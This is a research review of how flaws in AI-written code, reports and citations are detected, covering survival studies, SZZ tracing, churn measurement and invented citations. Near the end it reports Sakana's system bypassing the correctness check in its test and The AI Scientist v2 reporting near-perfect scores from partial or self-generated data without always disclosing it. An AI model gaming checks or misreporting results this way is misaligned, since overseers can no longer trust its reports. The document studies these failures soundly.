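The researchers found 484,366 issues. Code smells made up 89.3%, correctness errors, such as using an undefined variable, 6.0%, and risky security patterns 4.7%. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were real.

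Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project. They could track 464,900 issues, and 22.7% of those were still there.

| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If developers removed issues at a steady rate, the 21% left after less than three months would shrink to almost none by nine months. The flat pattern instead suggests that most issues disappear early and the rest stay indefinitely.

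An issue that disappears hasn't necessarily been repaired, because it also counts as resolved if someone deletes or completely rewrites its file. Liu and colleagues also collected changes from every branch of a project, including side versions that developers may never have merged, so some issues may never have reached the main version. The study has no comparison group of human-written code, because the researchers couldn't be sure that unsigned code was free of AI. The 22.7% therefore doesn't show that issues last longer in AI-written code.

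A free tool flags every one of these issues in seconds, so how long they last depends on whether anyone runs the tool and acts on its warnings, not on how hard they are to detect. Two of the cases Liu and colleagues describe show that a serious issue can last longer than a harmless one. In Stirling-PDF, a program for editing PDF files, Claude left an unused variable in the code. It did no harm, and a maintainer removed it the next day in response to a tool's warning. In Firecrawl, which collects text from websites, the agent Devin wrote a function that used a variable called "cache" without defining it. The function would crash whenever someone ran it, but 42 days passed before a maintainer fixed it.

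We can't tell how much of those 42 days passed before anyone noticed the issue. Of the 105,364 issues still present, some are in projects whose developers saw the warning and ignored it, and others are in projects where nobody ran the tool.

### Tracing bugs back to the change that caused them

The studies so far start with AI-written code and look forward. Researchers can also start with a bug fix and look back, usually with a method called *SZZ* after the initials of its three inventors. It has three steps:

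1. Find the changes that fixed bugs, for example by searching their descriptions for words such as "fix" or "crash".
2. List the lines that each fix edited or deleted.
3. Look up which earlier change last touched those lines, and blame that change for the bug.

Suppose an online shop should offer free delivery on orders over $40, but an AI agent set the threshold at $50 in March. When a developer corrects the number, SZZ correctly traces the error to the March change through the project's history. If somebody had reformatted the line in June, a simple version of SZZ would trace the error to the June change instead. If the agent had forgotten to handle canceled orders, the fix might only add new lines, and SZZ would have no old line to trace.

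Tracing by line fails for nearly a quarter of the bug fixes in a Linux kernel dataset. According to earlier studies cited in *AgentSZZ* (2026), 17.47% of the fixes changed or deleted no existing lines, and in another 7.20% the cause was in a different file from the fix. This may matter more for AI-written code, since many of its errors are omissions, like the incomplete fixes that Yu and colleagues found. Rahman and colleagues also cite a finding that switching the program that works out which lines changed alters the result for 6–13% of bug fixes.

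Language models can do this tracing better. A system in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) beat all earlier methods on four datasets by at least 9 points of F1, a score that combines the share of bug-introducing commits a method finds with the share of its picks that are correct. But the two studies that used SZZ to compare AI and human changes relied on older versions of it. Both traced bugs to AI changes less often than to human ones.

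*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from the same Python projects. It divided each project's period of agent use into quarters and counted the pull requests to which SZZ traced at least one later bug. The share of such pull requests was lower for agents in all four quarters, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last one, and even there it was tiny.

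In an earlier test, the tool they used found 67% of the changes that had caused bugs, but only 39% of the changes it flagged had actually caused one. Errors like these make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agent pull requests cause a bug, compared with 62 of 1,000 human ones, a ratio of about 1.6. With the tool's error rates, and false positives spread evenly over both groups, it would flag about 152 agent pull requests and 126 human ones, a ratio of only 1.2. Random error alone wouldn't reverse the ranking, but it could shrink a real difference enough for a small bias to reverse it.

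The share of agent pull requests to which SZZ traced a bug also fell between the second and third quarters. The researchers suggest that reviewers had learned to handle AI contributions or that the agents had improved. But data collection ended in November 2025, which left less time for people to find bugs in the later pull requests, so the share would have fallen even if quality had stayed the same.

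Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, report a much larger difference. They used a simplified version of SZZ on more than 60 million bug fixes. For each fix a person made to a file, they checked whether an AI agent had written the previous change to that file. They divided the share of fixes where it had by the agent's share of all changes in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean AI changes preceded bug fixes as often as expected by chance. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

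Khosravani and Mockus tested this shortcut against ordinary line-by-line SZZ on 357 cases. The two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether an AI or a person made the earlier change. This is weak evidence that the shortcut can identify AI changes, because line-by-line SZZ traced only 1.1% of the cases to an AI, and attributing every change to a person would have matched it just as often.

A more serious problem is that the study counts only fixes made by people, although agents make many of the fixes to AI-written code. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of the bug fixes to AI-written lines. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, people made only 27.4% of the verified fixes to agent merges, compared with 89.1% of those to human merges. If the same shares applied here, correcting for the missing fixes would multiply each ratio by about 3.3, to between 1.1 and 1.8.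 This estimate is rough because the two studies cover mostly different agents. With Xia and Miller's share, the ratios would only about double, and two of the three would stay below 1. Still, the omission is large enough to explain much of the result, perhaps all of it.

Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios their weakest evidence on quality. Their archive lacked 15–46% of the more recent changes, so the previous change on record was often not the actual previous change. They also found that developers completely reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's changes, compared with 1.6% of human changes in the same projects. OpenHands' changes were reversed more often than human ones, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%.

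The studies that found more fixing for AI-written code used better methods, especially the one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who checked whether each fix belonged to the earlier change. But their result and Xia and Miller's are both only just statistically significant. AI-written code from 2025 probably needed somewhat more early fixing than human code, but the evidence isn't strong enough to say how much more.

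### Vulnerabilities with an AI signature

By late March 2026, Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 security notices that came with a traceable fix. Judging how safe AI-written code is would also require knowing how much of the code behind those notices was AI-written and how long it had been in use.

The count also leaves out a lot of AI-written code that has no signature. Khosravani and Mockus found settings files for the AI code editor Cursor in 28,909 projects, but no changes with its signature. OpenAI's Codex usually works through pull requests, and maintainers often combine a pull request's edits into one change when they merge it, which can erase the agent's name. Of 84,704 projects known to have Codex pull requests, a search of the saved changes identified only 37.

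Most AI-written code is also too new for many of its vulnerabilities to have been found. Searching with AI may well have shortened that delay in 2026, but this would make the count harder to interpret, since a rise in known vulnerabilities could come from more AI-written code, worse code or better searching.

### What repair dates reveal about detection

Each study of AI-written code uses a different event as its sign that something was wrong.

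| Study | Event | Longest follow-up | Result for AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Maintainers merge a verified fix | 30 days | 1.62 times the odds for human code |
| Xia and Miller | A corrective change edits or deletes the line | 13 months | 1.49 times the rate for human code |
| Liu and colleagues | A tool's warning is gone from the latest version | Over 9 months | 22.7% of warnings remain, no human comparison |
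| *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* | SZZ traces a later bug fix to the pull request | About a year | Slightly lower than for human code, mostly not significant |
| Khosravani and Mockus | A person fixes a bug in a file that an AI changed last | Varies by project | 0.33 to 0.56 times the share expected by chance |

None of these events marks when somebody noticed the flaw. Bug report dates would come closer, although many developers fix flaws they notice without filing a report.

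A repair date sets an upper limit on how long a flaw took to surface, because somebody has to notice a flaw before fixing it. Half of the verified fixes in the 30-day study came within a week, so people or agents noticed a flaw in at least 2% of agent merges that quickly. Human merges had fewer such fixes, but the timing was similar. Together with the steady ratio in Xia and Miller's data, this suggests that AI-written code has more flaws that surface early, rather than flaws that surface later.

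Nobody knows how many flaws remain. Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% of the AI patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests were wrong. If 11% of merged agent pull requests were also wrong, developers would have fixed about two-fifths of those within 30 days, and 6–7% of all agent merges would still contain an error. The real figure could be lower, because maintainers reviewed some of these pull requests before merging them, or higher, because the patches Wang and colleagues couldn't judge may have been wrong too. Without an in-depth audit of a random sample of merged AI code, researchers can't tell from the repair dates whether its remaining flaws take longer to surface than those in human code.

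## How measurement choices change the results for AI-written code

Figures from GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, seemed to support the common claim that developers soon throw away AI-written code. In *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) examined 153 million changed lines and measured *churn*, the share of lines that developers reverted or substantially revised within two weeks. Churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 5.5% in 2023, and they projected 7.1% for 2024. They described churned code as incomplete or wrong when written, and linked the rise to Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant.

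Harding and Kloster didn't know which lines AI had written, so they could only compare calendar years. They reported a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, but they had assumed usage rates of 0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Almost anything that grew over those years would have correlated with churn about as closely. They also found that code less than two weeks old made up 71% of the code developers replaced in 2023, up from 65% in 2022. But that share would also rise if developers simply wrote more code, because there would be more young code to replace.

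GitClear's later *Atlas of Developer Analytics* compared developers instead of years. It reported that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, and 9 times as much churn. These multiples don't show whether heavy users churned a larger share of their code. If non-users churned 5% of their lines and the rest was durable, heavy users would have churned between 4.5% and 10.6% of theirs. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) also raises the possibility that the heaviest users were already the most productive developers. After a larger study of code changes from 2023 to 2026, Harding told LeadDev that churn had risen "only somewhat".

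### Counting lines or counting pull requests

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) tested the claim on code traceable to particular AI agents. They tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, and compared agent lines with human lines in the same project. They tracked every line for at least five months, until the end of 2025.

Within two weeks of the merge, developers had modified 9.6% of the lines written by humans and 12.0% of those written by Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks. They had modified 8.3% of the lines written by four agents that work under a developer's supervision (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). These rates include trivial edits, so they aren't comparable with GitClear's.

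Over the whole period, developers modified agent-written lines later than human-written ones when each pull request counted equally (hazard ratio 0.83). When each line counted equally instead, the ratio was 0.91 and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

When a study measures the share of lines that developers later modify, the result can depend on a single large pull request. Suppose that 1,000 pull requests add ten lines each and one adds 10,000. Developers later modify 30% of the lines in the small pull requests. If they also rewrite the whole of the large one, they have modified 65% of all lines. If they leave it alone, they have modified 15%. If each pull request counts equally, the average is about 30% in both cases. Both methods are reasonable, since counting lines measures how much code lasts and counting pull requests measures what happens to a typical contribution.

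In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues reanalyzed the same code to find out how much such choices matter. They varied nine of them:

- how to follow a line when it moves
- which files to include
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
- which edits count as a modification
- how to work out why a developer made an edit
- whether to compare code across projects or only within them
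- how to calculate uncertainty
- how long to watch the code
- how to identify who made a later edit

The table shows some of their hazard ratios for comparisons across all projects. A ratio below 1 means that developers modified agent code later than human code.

| Version of the analysis | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Each pull request counts once | 0.72 | 1.19 |
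| Each block of adjacent lines counts once | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| Each line counts once, including third-party and machine-generated files | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| A sample of at most 20 files per pull request and 100 lines per file | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| The same sample, with lines followed by line number | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Each line counts once, only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | too few | 1.70 |

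One pull request accounts for much of the variation for Devin. It added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, or 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the study. Developers modified only 4.8% of the lines it added. Without this pull request, the ratio in the first row rises from 0.90 to 1.42. The sample in the fifth row has a similar effect because it drops most of the lines in very large pull requests.

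The low ratios in the fourth row come from files that nobody edits by hand. Almost all the lines in these files were in human pull requests, and most were in a single bundled file. When a project regenerates such a file, every line in it counts as modified at once.

The ratio in the last row differs because some pull requests were excluded, not because the rest were followed for longer. Requiring eight months of follow-up removes 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the one in pdfme. When Rahman and colleagues dropped the same pull requests but followed the others for only five months, the ratio was almost the same, at 1.72. These two effects are easy to confuse in a study of detection time, because a longer minimum follow-up always excludes the newest work.

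### When a line counts as gone

When a programmer adds a line at the top of a file, every line below it gets a new number, and a program that tracks lines by number may count those lines as modified even though their text is the same. Rahman and colleagues checked about 300 lines by hand and found that 36% of the modifications reported by line-number tracking were real, compared with 99% for a method that followed each line through moves and renames.

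In an earlier version of *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab reported that developers had modified 54% of agent lines and 69% of human lines. In the later version, the figures were 23% and 30%. The set of projects also changed slightly, but a different way of tracking lines is more likely to explain such a large drop.

Gurov measured the same problem in older code, using 32.5 million new lines in 120 TypeScript projects. He matched each deleted line against added lines and found that 8.3 million lines that appeared to be deleted had survived. Developers had moved 1.8 million of them to another file and rewritten 6.5 million. Counting these as deletions would add three false deletions for every four real ones and cut the median life of a line from 3.0 years to 1.3. The 3.0-year figure may be somewhat too high, because Gurov's manual checks suggest that the matching missed about a quarter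 of real deletions.

Lines disappear for very different reasons. Gurov separates *removal*, in which a line disappears with its file or in a large deletion, from *local revision*, in which a developer deletes or rewrites the line in a small edit. Removal usually follows from a decision about a whole feature or module. Of the lines that developers added in one commit and later deleted, two-thirds disappeared together in a single commit.

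Gurov then tried to predict which lines would disappear first, using only information available when developers wrote them. Given two lines from the same project, his model ordered them correctly 71% of the time for local revision but only about 55% of the time for removal, compared with 50% for guessing. He had earlier combined all deletions, got 54%, and wrongly concluded that nobody could predict a line's future. Of the 22 published studies he reviewed, 20 also treated every way a line can disappear as the same event.

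The distinction between removing code and revising it locally matters for measuring flaws because removal is a competing event, while a local revision may be the repair. But many local revisions have nothing to do with errors. Gurov read a sample of revised lines and found mostly small follow-up edits, such as renaming a label.

### Why a modified line is not a detected flaw

Developers also modify code to add features, update it for new versions of other software or make it easier to read. They can leave a flawed line alone for years because they rarely work on that part of the program. Rahman and Shihab suggest that developers may also hesitate to touch agent code that nobody clearly owns. A low modification rate could therefore mean that code has few flaws or that nobody has found its flaws.

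Early modifications are especially hard to interpret because some just finish the original job. Devin's edits to its own code typically came 2.8 days after the merge. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 of these edits and judged that 14 were part of the same work as the original pull request. Two-week churn would include edits like these.

To separate bug fixes from other changes, Rahman and Shihab searched the description of each modifying commit for keywords. They classed 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code as corrective, compared with 32.5% for human code. The method is easy to get wrong. The keywords for preventive work, such as security improvements, included "auth". When the program also searched inside longer words, it found "auth" in "Co-authored-by", the line that agents add to sign their commits. The share of commits classed as preventive was then 29.7% for agent code and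 18.8% for human code, largely because of these signatures. Matching only whole words removed the error.

Keywords are a poor guide even when matched as whole words. Rahman and colleagues compared several methods with human labels for 618 commits, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Keyword rules scored 0.38. Language models scored about 0.7, roughly the same as two people compared with each other.

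Keyword rules wrongly classed one commit as a bug fix because its description began "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". The commit changed 128 lines that Devin had written, but only to make them follow the project's formatting rules. A study that relied on keywords would have counted those lines as corrected, even though none of them had caused the program to produce a wrong result.

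After adjusting for the language models' errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about 24% of modifying commits fixed a defect, with almost no difference between supervised agents, Devin and people. Because this is a share of the changes rather than of the code, if developers modified one group's code half as often, it would receive half as many fixes with the same 24%.

### How many independent observations there are

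When a developer rewrites a 1,000-line file, one decision produces 1,000 modifications in the data. A standard Cox model treats each line as separate evidence, which makes the margin of error far too small. *Clustering* corrects this by allowing the outcomes of lines in the same group, such as a project, to be correlated.

Clustering by project can make a confidence interval much wider. For Devin lines compared with human lines across all projects, the 95% confidence interval was 0.88 to 0.91 without clustering and 0.43 to 1.89 with it. The second interval is about 48 times as wide on the logarithmic scale that the model uses. Since the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, the 466,000 lines in this comparison carried about as much information as 200 independent ones.

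In Gurov's first models, lines committed at night were deleted at a different rate from other lines, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. After he clustered by project, the p-value rose to 0.22. Nine of the fifteen effects he tested looked significant only without clustering.

Rahman and colleagues combined the choices that affect survival into 88 versions of the analysis, 44 for supervised agents and 44 for Devin. In each set, half the versions compared code across all projects and half compared code only within the same project.

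For Devin, the result depended largely on how uncertainty was calculated. When every line counted as independent, 15 of the 22 comparisons across projects showed that developers modified Devin code sooner than human code. Clustering by pull request reduced this to nine, and clustering by project to three. The researchers then shuffled the authorship labels on the pull requests and repeated the analysis 500 times. The shuffled data often produced at least three such results, so chance could explain the three that remained.

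Comparing code only within projects matters because Devin was used in a small and unusual set of them. Only 31 of the 215 projects had both Devin and human code, and projects with Devin code tended to have more contributors. None of the 22 within-project comparisons showed a difference once the researchers clustered by project. But with so few projects, they could have reliably detected only differences of about threefold or more, so the data can't show that Devin code lasts as long as human code.

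The results for supervised agents were much steadier. In 42 of the 44 versions, the estimates showed developers modifying the agents' code later than human code. With clustering by project, 24 of these differences were significant, more than the shuffled labels usually produced. Only one version showed a significant difference in the opposite direction, and it used the unreliable line numbers.

Most of this result comes from Copilot, whose lines developers modified at about two-thirds the rate of human-written lines in the same projects. The estimates for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were too uncertain to distinguish their code from human code. All the pull requests date from before August 2025, so the result may not hold for newer agents. It is still good evidence against the claim that developers quickly discard AI-written code, but it doesn't show whether that code has fewer flaws.

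Individual projects can differ sharply from the average. In one project, developers modified 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans. In another, they modified 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the humans' lines, but the agents had written only 30 lines.

### Five published designs on the same data

Studies of merged AI code use different data and different methods, so when they disagree, readers can't tell from the results alone which difference is the cause. Rahman and colleagues therefore applied the designs of five studies, as closely as they could, to their own data. Two of the designs came from Xia and Miller and from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. In the other three studies, Popescu and colleagues measured how many new lines stay unchanged for up to three weeks, Kraishan counted follow-up commits within 90 days, and Sawada and colleagues looked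 at who maintains the files that agents create.

| Study | Original result | Same design on the new data | After one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Bug fixes change AI-written lines at 1.49 times the human rate | 1.37 times, with language models sorting the commits | 0.68 times, with keywords tried first |
| Popescu and colleagues | Human commits keep all their lines more often than those of any agent | Claude Code and Devin lines last less well than human ones, Copilot lines better | Within projects, only Copilot differs, and its lines last longer |
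| Kraishan | Copilot code needs fewer follow-up commits than human code | The same | No agent differs once the model accounts for the project |
| Sawada and colleagues | People do about 83% of the maintenance | 88% | 70%, counting only pull requests that modify Devin code in the first week |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agent merges have 1.62 times the odds of a verified fix | Developers modify 52% of Devin's pull requests and 46% of human ones | The difference reverses within projects that have both |

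People did most of the maintenance in every version of Sawada and colleagues' design, so only the size of that result is in doubt. The last row doesn't really test Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' finding, because Rahman and colleagues had data on modifications of every kind but not on verified fixes.

The first row matters most for flaws, because the choice of classifier reverses the direction of the result. The estimate is 1.37 with language models and 0.68 with keyword rules, and neither is significantly different from 1. The language models agreed with people much better than the keyword rules did, so 1.37 is more credible, and it's close to the original 1.49. The new data therefore give weak support to Xia and Miller's result, though they are also consistent with no difference. Xia and Miller's own classifier also started with rules, but it had agreed almost perfectly with human labels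 on 100 commits.

### What a study of detection time must state

In the earlier example, an online shop's AI agent set the free-delivery threshold at $50 instead of $40. Suppose the shop merges the code on March 1. A developer moves the line to another file on April 1, and a formatting tool splits it into two lines on May 1. A customer reports the wrong threshold on June 10, and a developer corrects it on September 1.

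| What the study records | Date | Days since the merge |
|---|---|---|
| The line leaves its original position | April 1 | 31 |
| The text of the line first changes | May 1 | 61 |
| Somebody notices the flaw | June 10 | 101 |
| A developer repairs it | September 1 | 184 |

Only the third row is a detection time. Ignoring minor edits wouldn't solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues also tried a stricter definition that counts only changes to the code's structure, not to names, values or formatting. This definition would skip the formatting change on May 1, but it would also skip the repair, which changes only a number.

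A study of detection time has to track the flaw rather than the line of code, because a wrong threshold can survive when developers move or reformat its line, and a missing check has no line to track. If researchers have a test that exposes the flaw, they can run it on each later version to see how long the flaw remained. To learn when somebody noticed it, they also need bug reports, review comments or messages. They should state which of these count as detection, whether a tool's warning counts if nobody reads it, and who confirms that a reported flaw is real. They should separately report flaws that disappeared when developers deleted or replaced the code for other reasons.

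Researchers should state whether each flaw, each piece of work or each project counts equally. Suppose an audit finds 40 flaws in one program after 36 months, while users of ten other programs find one flaw in each after two months. The median detection time is 36 months if each flaw counts equally and two months if each program does.

Clustering detection times by project may not be enough. When a new AI model searches hundreds of projects in the same month, as happened in 2026, flaws in unrelated projects surface together. Researchers then need to know which search found each flaw so they can treat discoveries from the same search as related.

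Finally, a study has to report how much checking each kind of work received. Comparing code within the same project doesn't make the checking equal, because a team can review its agents' work very differently from its own. Researchers would need to record how long reviewers spent on each piece of work and which tests and tools they used.

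## Flaws in AI-written prose, citations and analysis

A report with a wrong sentence looks like any other report, while a bug may make a program crash or fail a test. The error in the report surfaces only if someone checks a source, repeats the analysis, or acts on the conclusion and traces the bad result back to the report.

Suppose an AI-written report with five flaws recommends that a city make its buses free. The table lists the flaws roughly in order of how hard each is to check for.

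| Flaw | Example in the bus report | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | The report cites a study that doesn't exist | Search for the title |
| Real citation that doesn't support the claim | It says free buses reduce car traffic, but the cited study found that most new passengers used to walk | Read the study |
| Wrong calculation | It counts one month's lost fares as a whole year's | Repeat the calculation from the city's accounts |
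| Unsound inference | It credits free fares for a rise in passengers in another city, which also doubled its routes that year | Find out what else changed and judge whether the conclusion follows |
| Missing consideration | It never asks whether the city has enough drivers | Think of a question that the text doesn't raise |

The order is only approximate, since figures that don't add up may be easier to spot than a misused citation to a book that few libraries own. But a program can search for cited titles, while noticing an omission takes someone who knows the subject well. If the city makes its buses free and then runs short of drivers, people will notice the long waits but may blame the bus company and never look at the report again.

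### Six cases and the checks that exposed them

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report on a system for enforcing conditions on welfare payments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the report, released emails showing that a journalist contacted the department on August 22 about errors a welfare academic had found. Newsday (2025) identifies the academic as Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. It also cited a real article under a wrong title to support a point about modular software design, but the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. According to Newsday, the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment as well.

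Deloitte said it had used generative AI to complete and format citations, which had probably contributed to the errors. The department published a corrected version on October 3. Eleven days later, Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* that two academics questioned the relevance of their own work to the corrected report and feared that Deloitte had merely replaced false references with real ones. If they were right, only someone who reads the sources will notice the new flaws, whereas a title search could expose the old ones. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* records another round of corrections in February 2026.

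Fortune (2025) describes a similar Deloitte report on health care staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The report cited papers supposedly co-written by researchers who said they had never worked together. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and denied that AI had written the report.

In February 2025, the AI company Sakana claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer could write AI chip code that ran 10 to 100 times faster. One user measured a threefold slowdown instead, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) explains that the system had bypassed the part of the test that checked whether its answers were correct.

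Two more cases come from automated searches of published research. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) examined papers from a leading AI conference, and *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) examined biomedical papers. In one of the biomedical papers, on a type of urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented.

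| Work | Delivered | Flaw became public | Who found it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's claimed speed-ups | February 2025 | Within days | Users of the social network X | Running the code |
| Deloitte's Canadian report | May 2025 | November 2025 | The Independent, a news outlet | Looking up papers and asking their supposed authors |
| Deloitte's Australian report | July 4, 2025 | August 22, 2025 | A welfare law researcher | Looking for the cited works and asking a supposed author |
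| The corrected Australian report | October 3, 2025 | October 14, 2025 | Two academics it cited | Comparing the report with their own work |
| 53 NeurIPS papers | Late 2025 | January 21, 2026 | GPTZero, an AI detection company | Automated search, then checking by people |
| Paper on urinary surgery | 2025 | May 2026 | Topaz and colleagues | Automated comparison with databases |

These delays are upper limits, because the people who found the flaws knew about them before the public did. Flaws that were easier to detect also didn't always surface sooner. The invented citations in the original Australian report took 49 days to come to light, although a title search would have exposed them, while the irrelevant ones in the corrected version took 11. By October, academics were examining the report closely, and the two who objected had written the cited works themselves. Sakana's error surfaced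 quickly because the company had made a bold claim that outsiders could test.

Publicized cases over-represent flaws that are easy to prove. A journalist can report that a cited book doesn't exist without understanding its subject, and the firm that cited it can't dispute the report. None of the six cases became public because the work omitted a consideration, but this is weak evidence about how common such omissions are, since the six cases include only flaws that somebody found.

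Court filings have the same bias. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up every case the other side cites, so false citations in court are checked unusually thoroughly. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly false citations. It grew from about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,184 by October 10, 2026 (Vaquill, 2026). The increase could come from more use of AI or from more checking. The database gives the date of each decision but not of the filing, so researchers can't use it to calculate detection times.

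### How invented citations get past review

Researchers can count invented citations on a large scale because a program can look up titles. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers with databases of published work. Some real references never match, for example because a program misreads the title, so the study counted only the excess over the unmatched share from before language models were widely used. By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of social science papers. The study estimates that papers added to four archives in 2025 contain 146,932 invented references.

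Most of these invented references pass the usual checks. About 79% got past the moderators of the preprint site arXiv. The moderators may not have noticed the other 21%, because they don't systematically check reference lists and may have rejected those papers for other reasons. In a sample of biology preprints that journals later published, 85% of the invented references were still in the published version. Journal review caught at most the other 15%, because an author may drop a reference while revising without realizing that it is false.

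The number of invented references found also depends on how researchers search for them. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identification number and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers. By the end of 2025, the rate was about 51 per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of the references they could check. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is about twenty times as high. Their estimate may include some real but obscure works, but invented references often have no identification number, and Topaz and colleagues would have missed those.

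*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies the 100 invented citations from the NeurIPS papers by their main problem. Sixty-six were entirely made up, and 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a false title. Ansari considers citations that link to a different real paper the hardest to catch, because a reader who clicks the link may assume the citation is correct. This ranking is one person's judgment, not a measurement of how long readers took to notice the errors.

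*machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes a statement from the conference's board that three to five experts reviewed each of these papers and that the conference had told them to report invented material. Yet one published citation named its author as "Firstname Lastname". Unless the paper's author added that citation after the review, nobody can have read the reference list carefully.

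Automated checks would catch many of these citations, but people still have to review the results. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, found 464 suspicious references in an initial search. It could confirm only 30 of them as invented, though by a strict standard.

An invented citation can also become harder to detect over time. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Someone who searches for such a title will find it and may conclude that the work is real. Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so it would miss the most widely copied invented citations.

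### Whether sources support the claims

Finding a misused source takes longer, because someone has to read it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models by having them search the web and write reports with citations. The researchers checked whether each link worked, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. A language model made the last two judgments, after the researchers had compared 50 to 100 of its verdicts with their own. The table shows the results for four models.

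| Model | Link works | Page is on the right topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Clicking every link in GPT-5.4's reports would have revealed no problems. Skimming the linked pages would have revealed problems with about 6% of the citations, and comparing the pages with the claims they were cited for would have revealed problems with 52%.

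The true share of unsupported claims is probably lower, because the language model counted a claim as unsupported whenever it was uncertain. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence that had none, including some it may not have been meant to cover. Other tests give quite different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which sources supported 78% to 94% of claims, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

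A claim can also be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims had support from a different source cited in the same answer, or from a page that the chatbot had found but not cited. Claims without support from any of these pages were less accurate. The citation is flawed in all these cases, but a reader who checks only that source can't tell whether the citation is misplaced or the claim is false.

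More research by the AI doesn't necessarily make its claims better supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic, so the reports would have looked just as reliable to someone who only clicked the links. The experiment tested only two models, and newer ones may handle large amounts of material better.

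UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialized legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering gave false or unsupported information at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Hidden faults in AI-run research

An AI system that runs its own experiments can make mistakes that don't show in the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, sorting strings of symbols by a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't have seen it before.

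In one experiment, the researchers secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a legitimate method could score no more than about 80% or 70%. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had used only part of the data or generated its own data, and its papers didn't always mention this. When they didn't, a reader would have had no reason to doubt the scores.

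Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. A researcher who tries many methods on the same test data and reports the best score will overstate how well that method works, because some of its success was luck. Luo and colleagues had each system choose from five candidate projects, then reversed the test scores so that the project with the worst training results had the best test score. After the change, The AI Scientist v2 chose that project 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%. The finished paper would present the chosen result without showing how the system had picked it.

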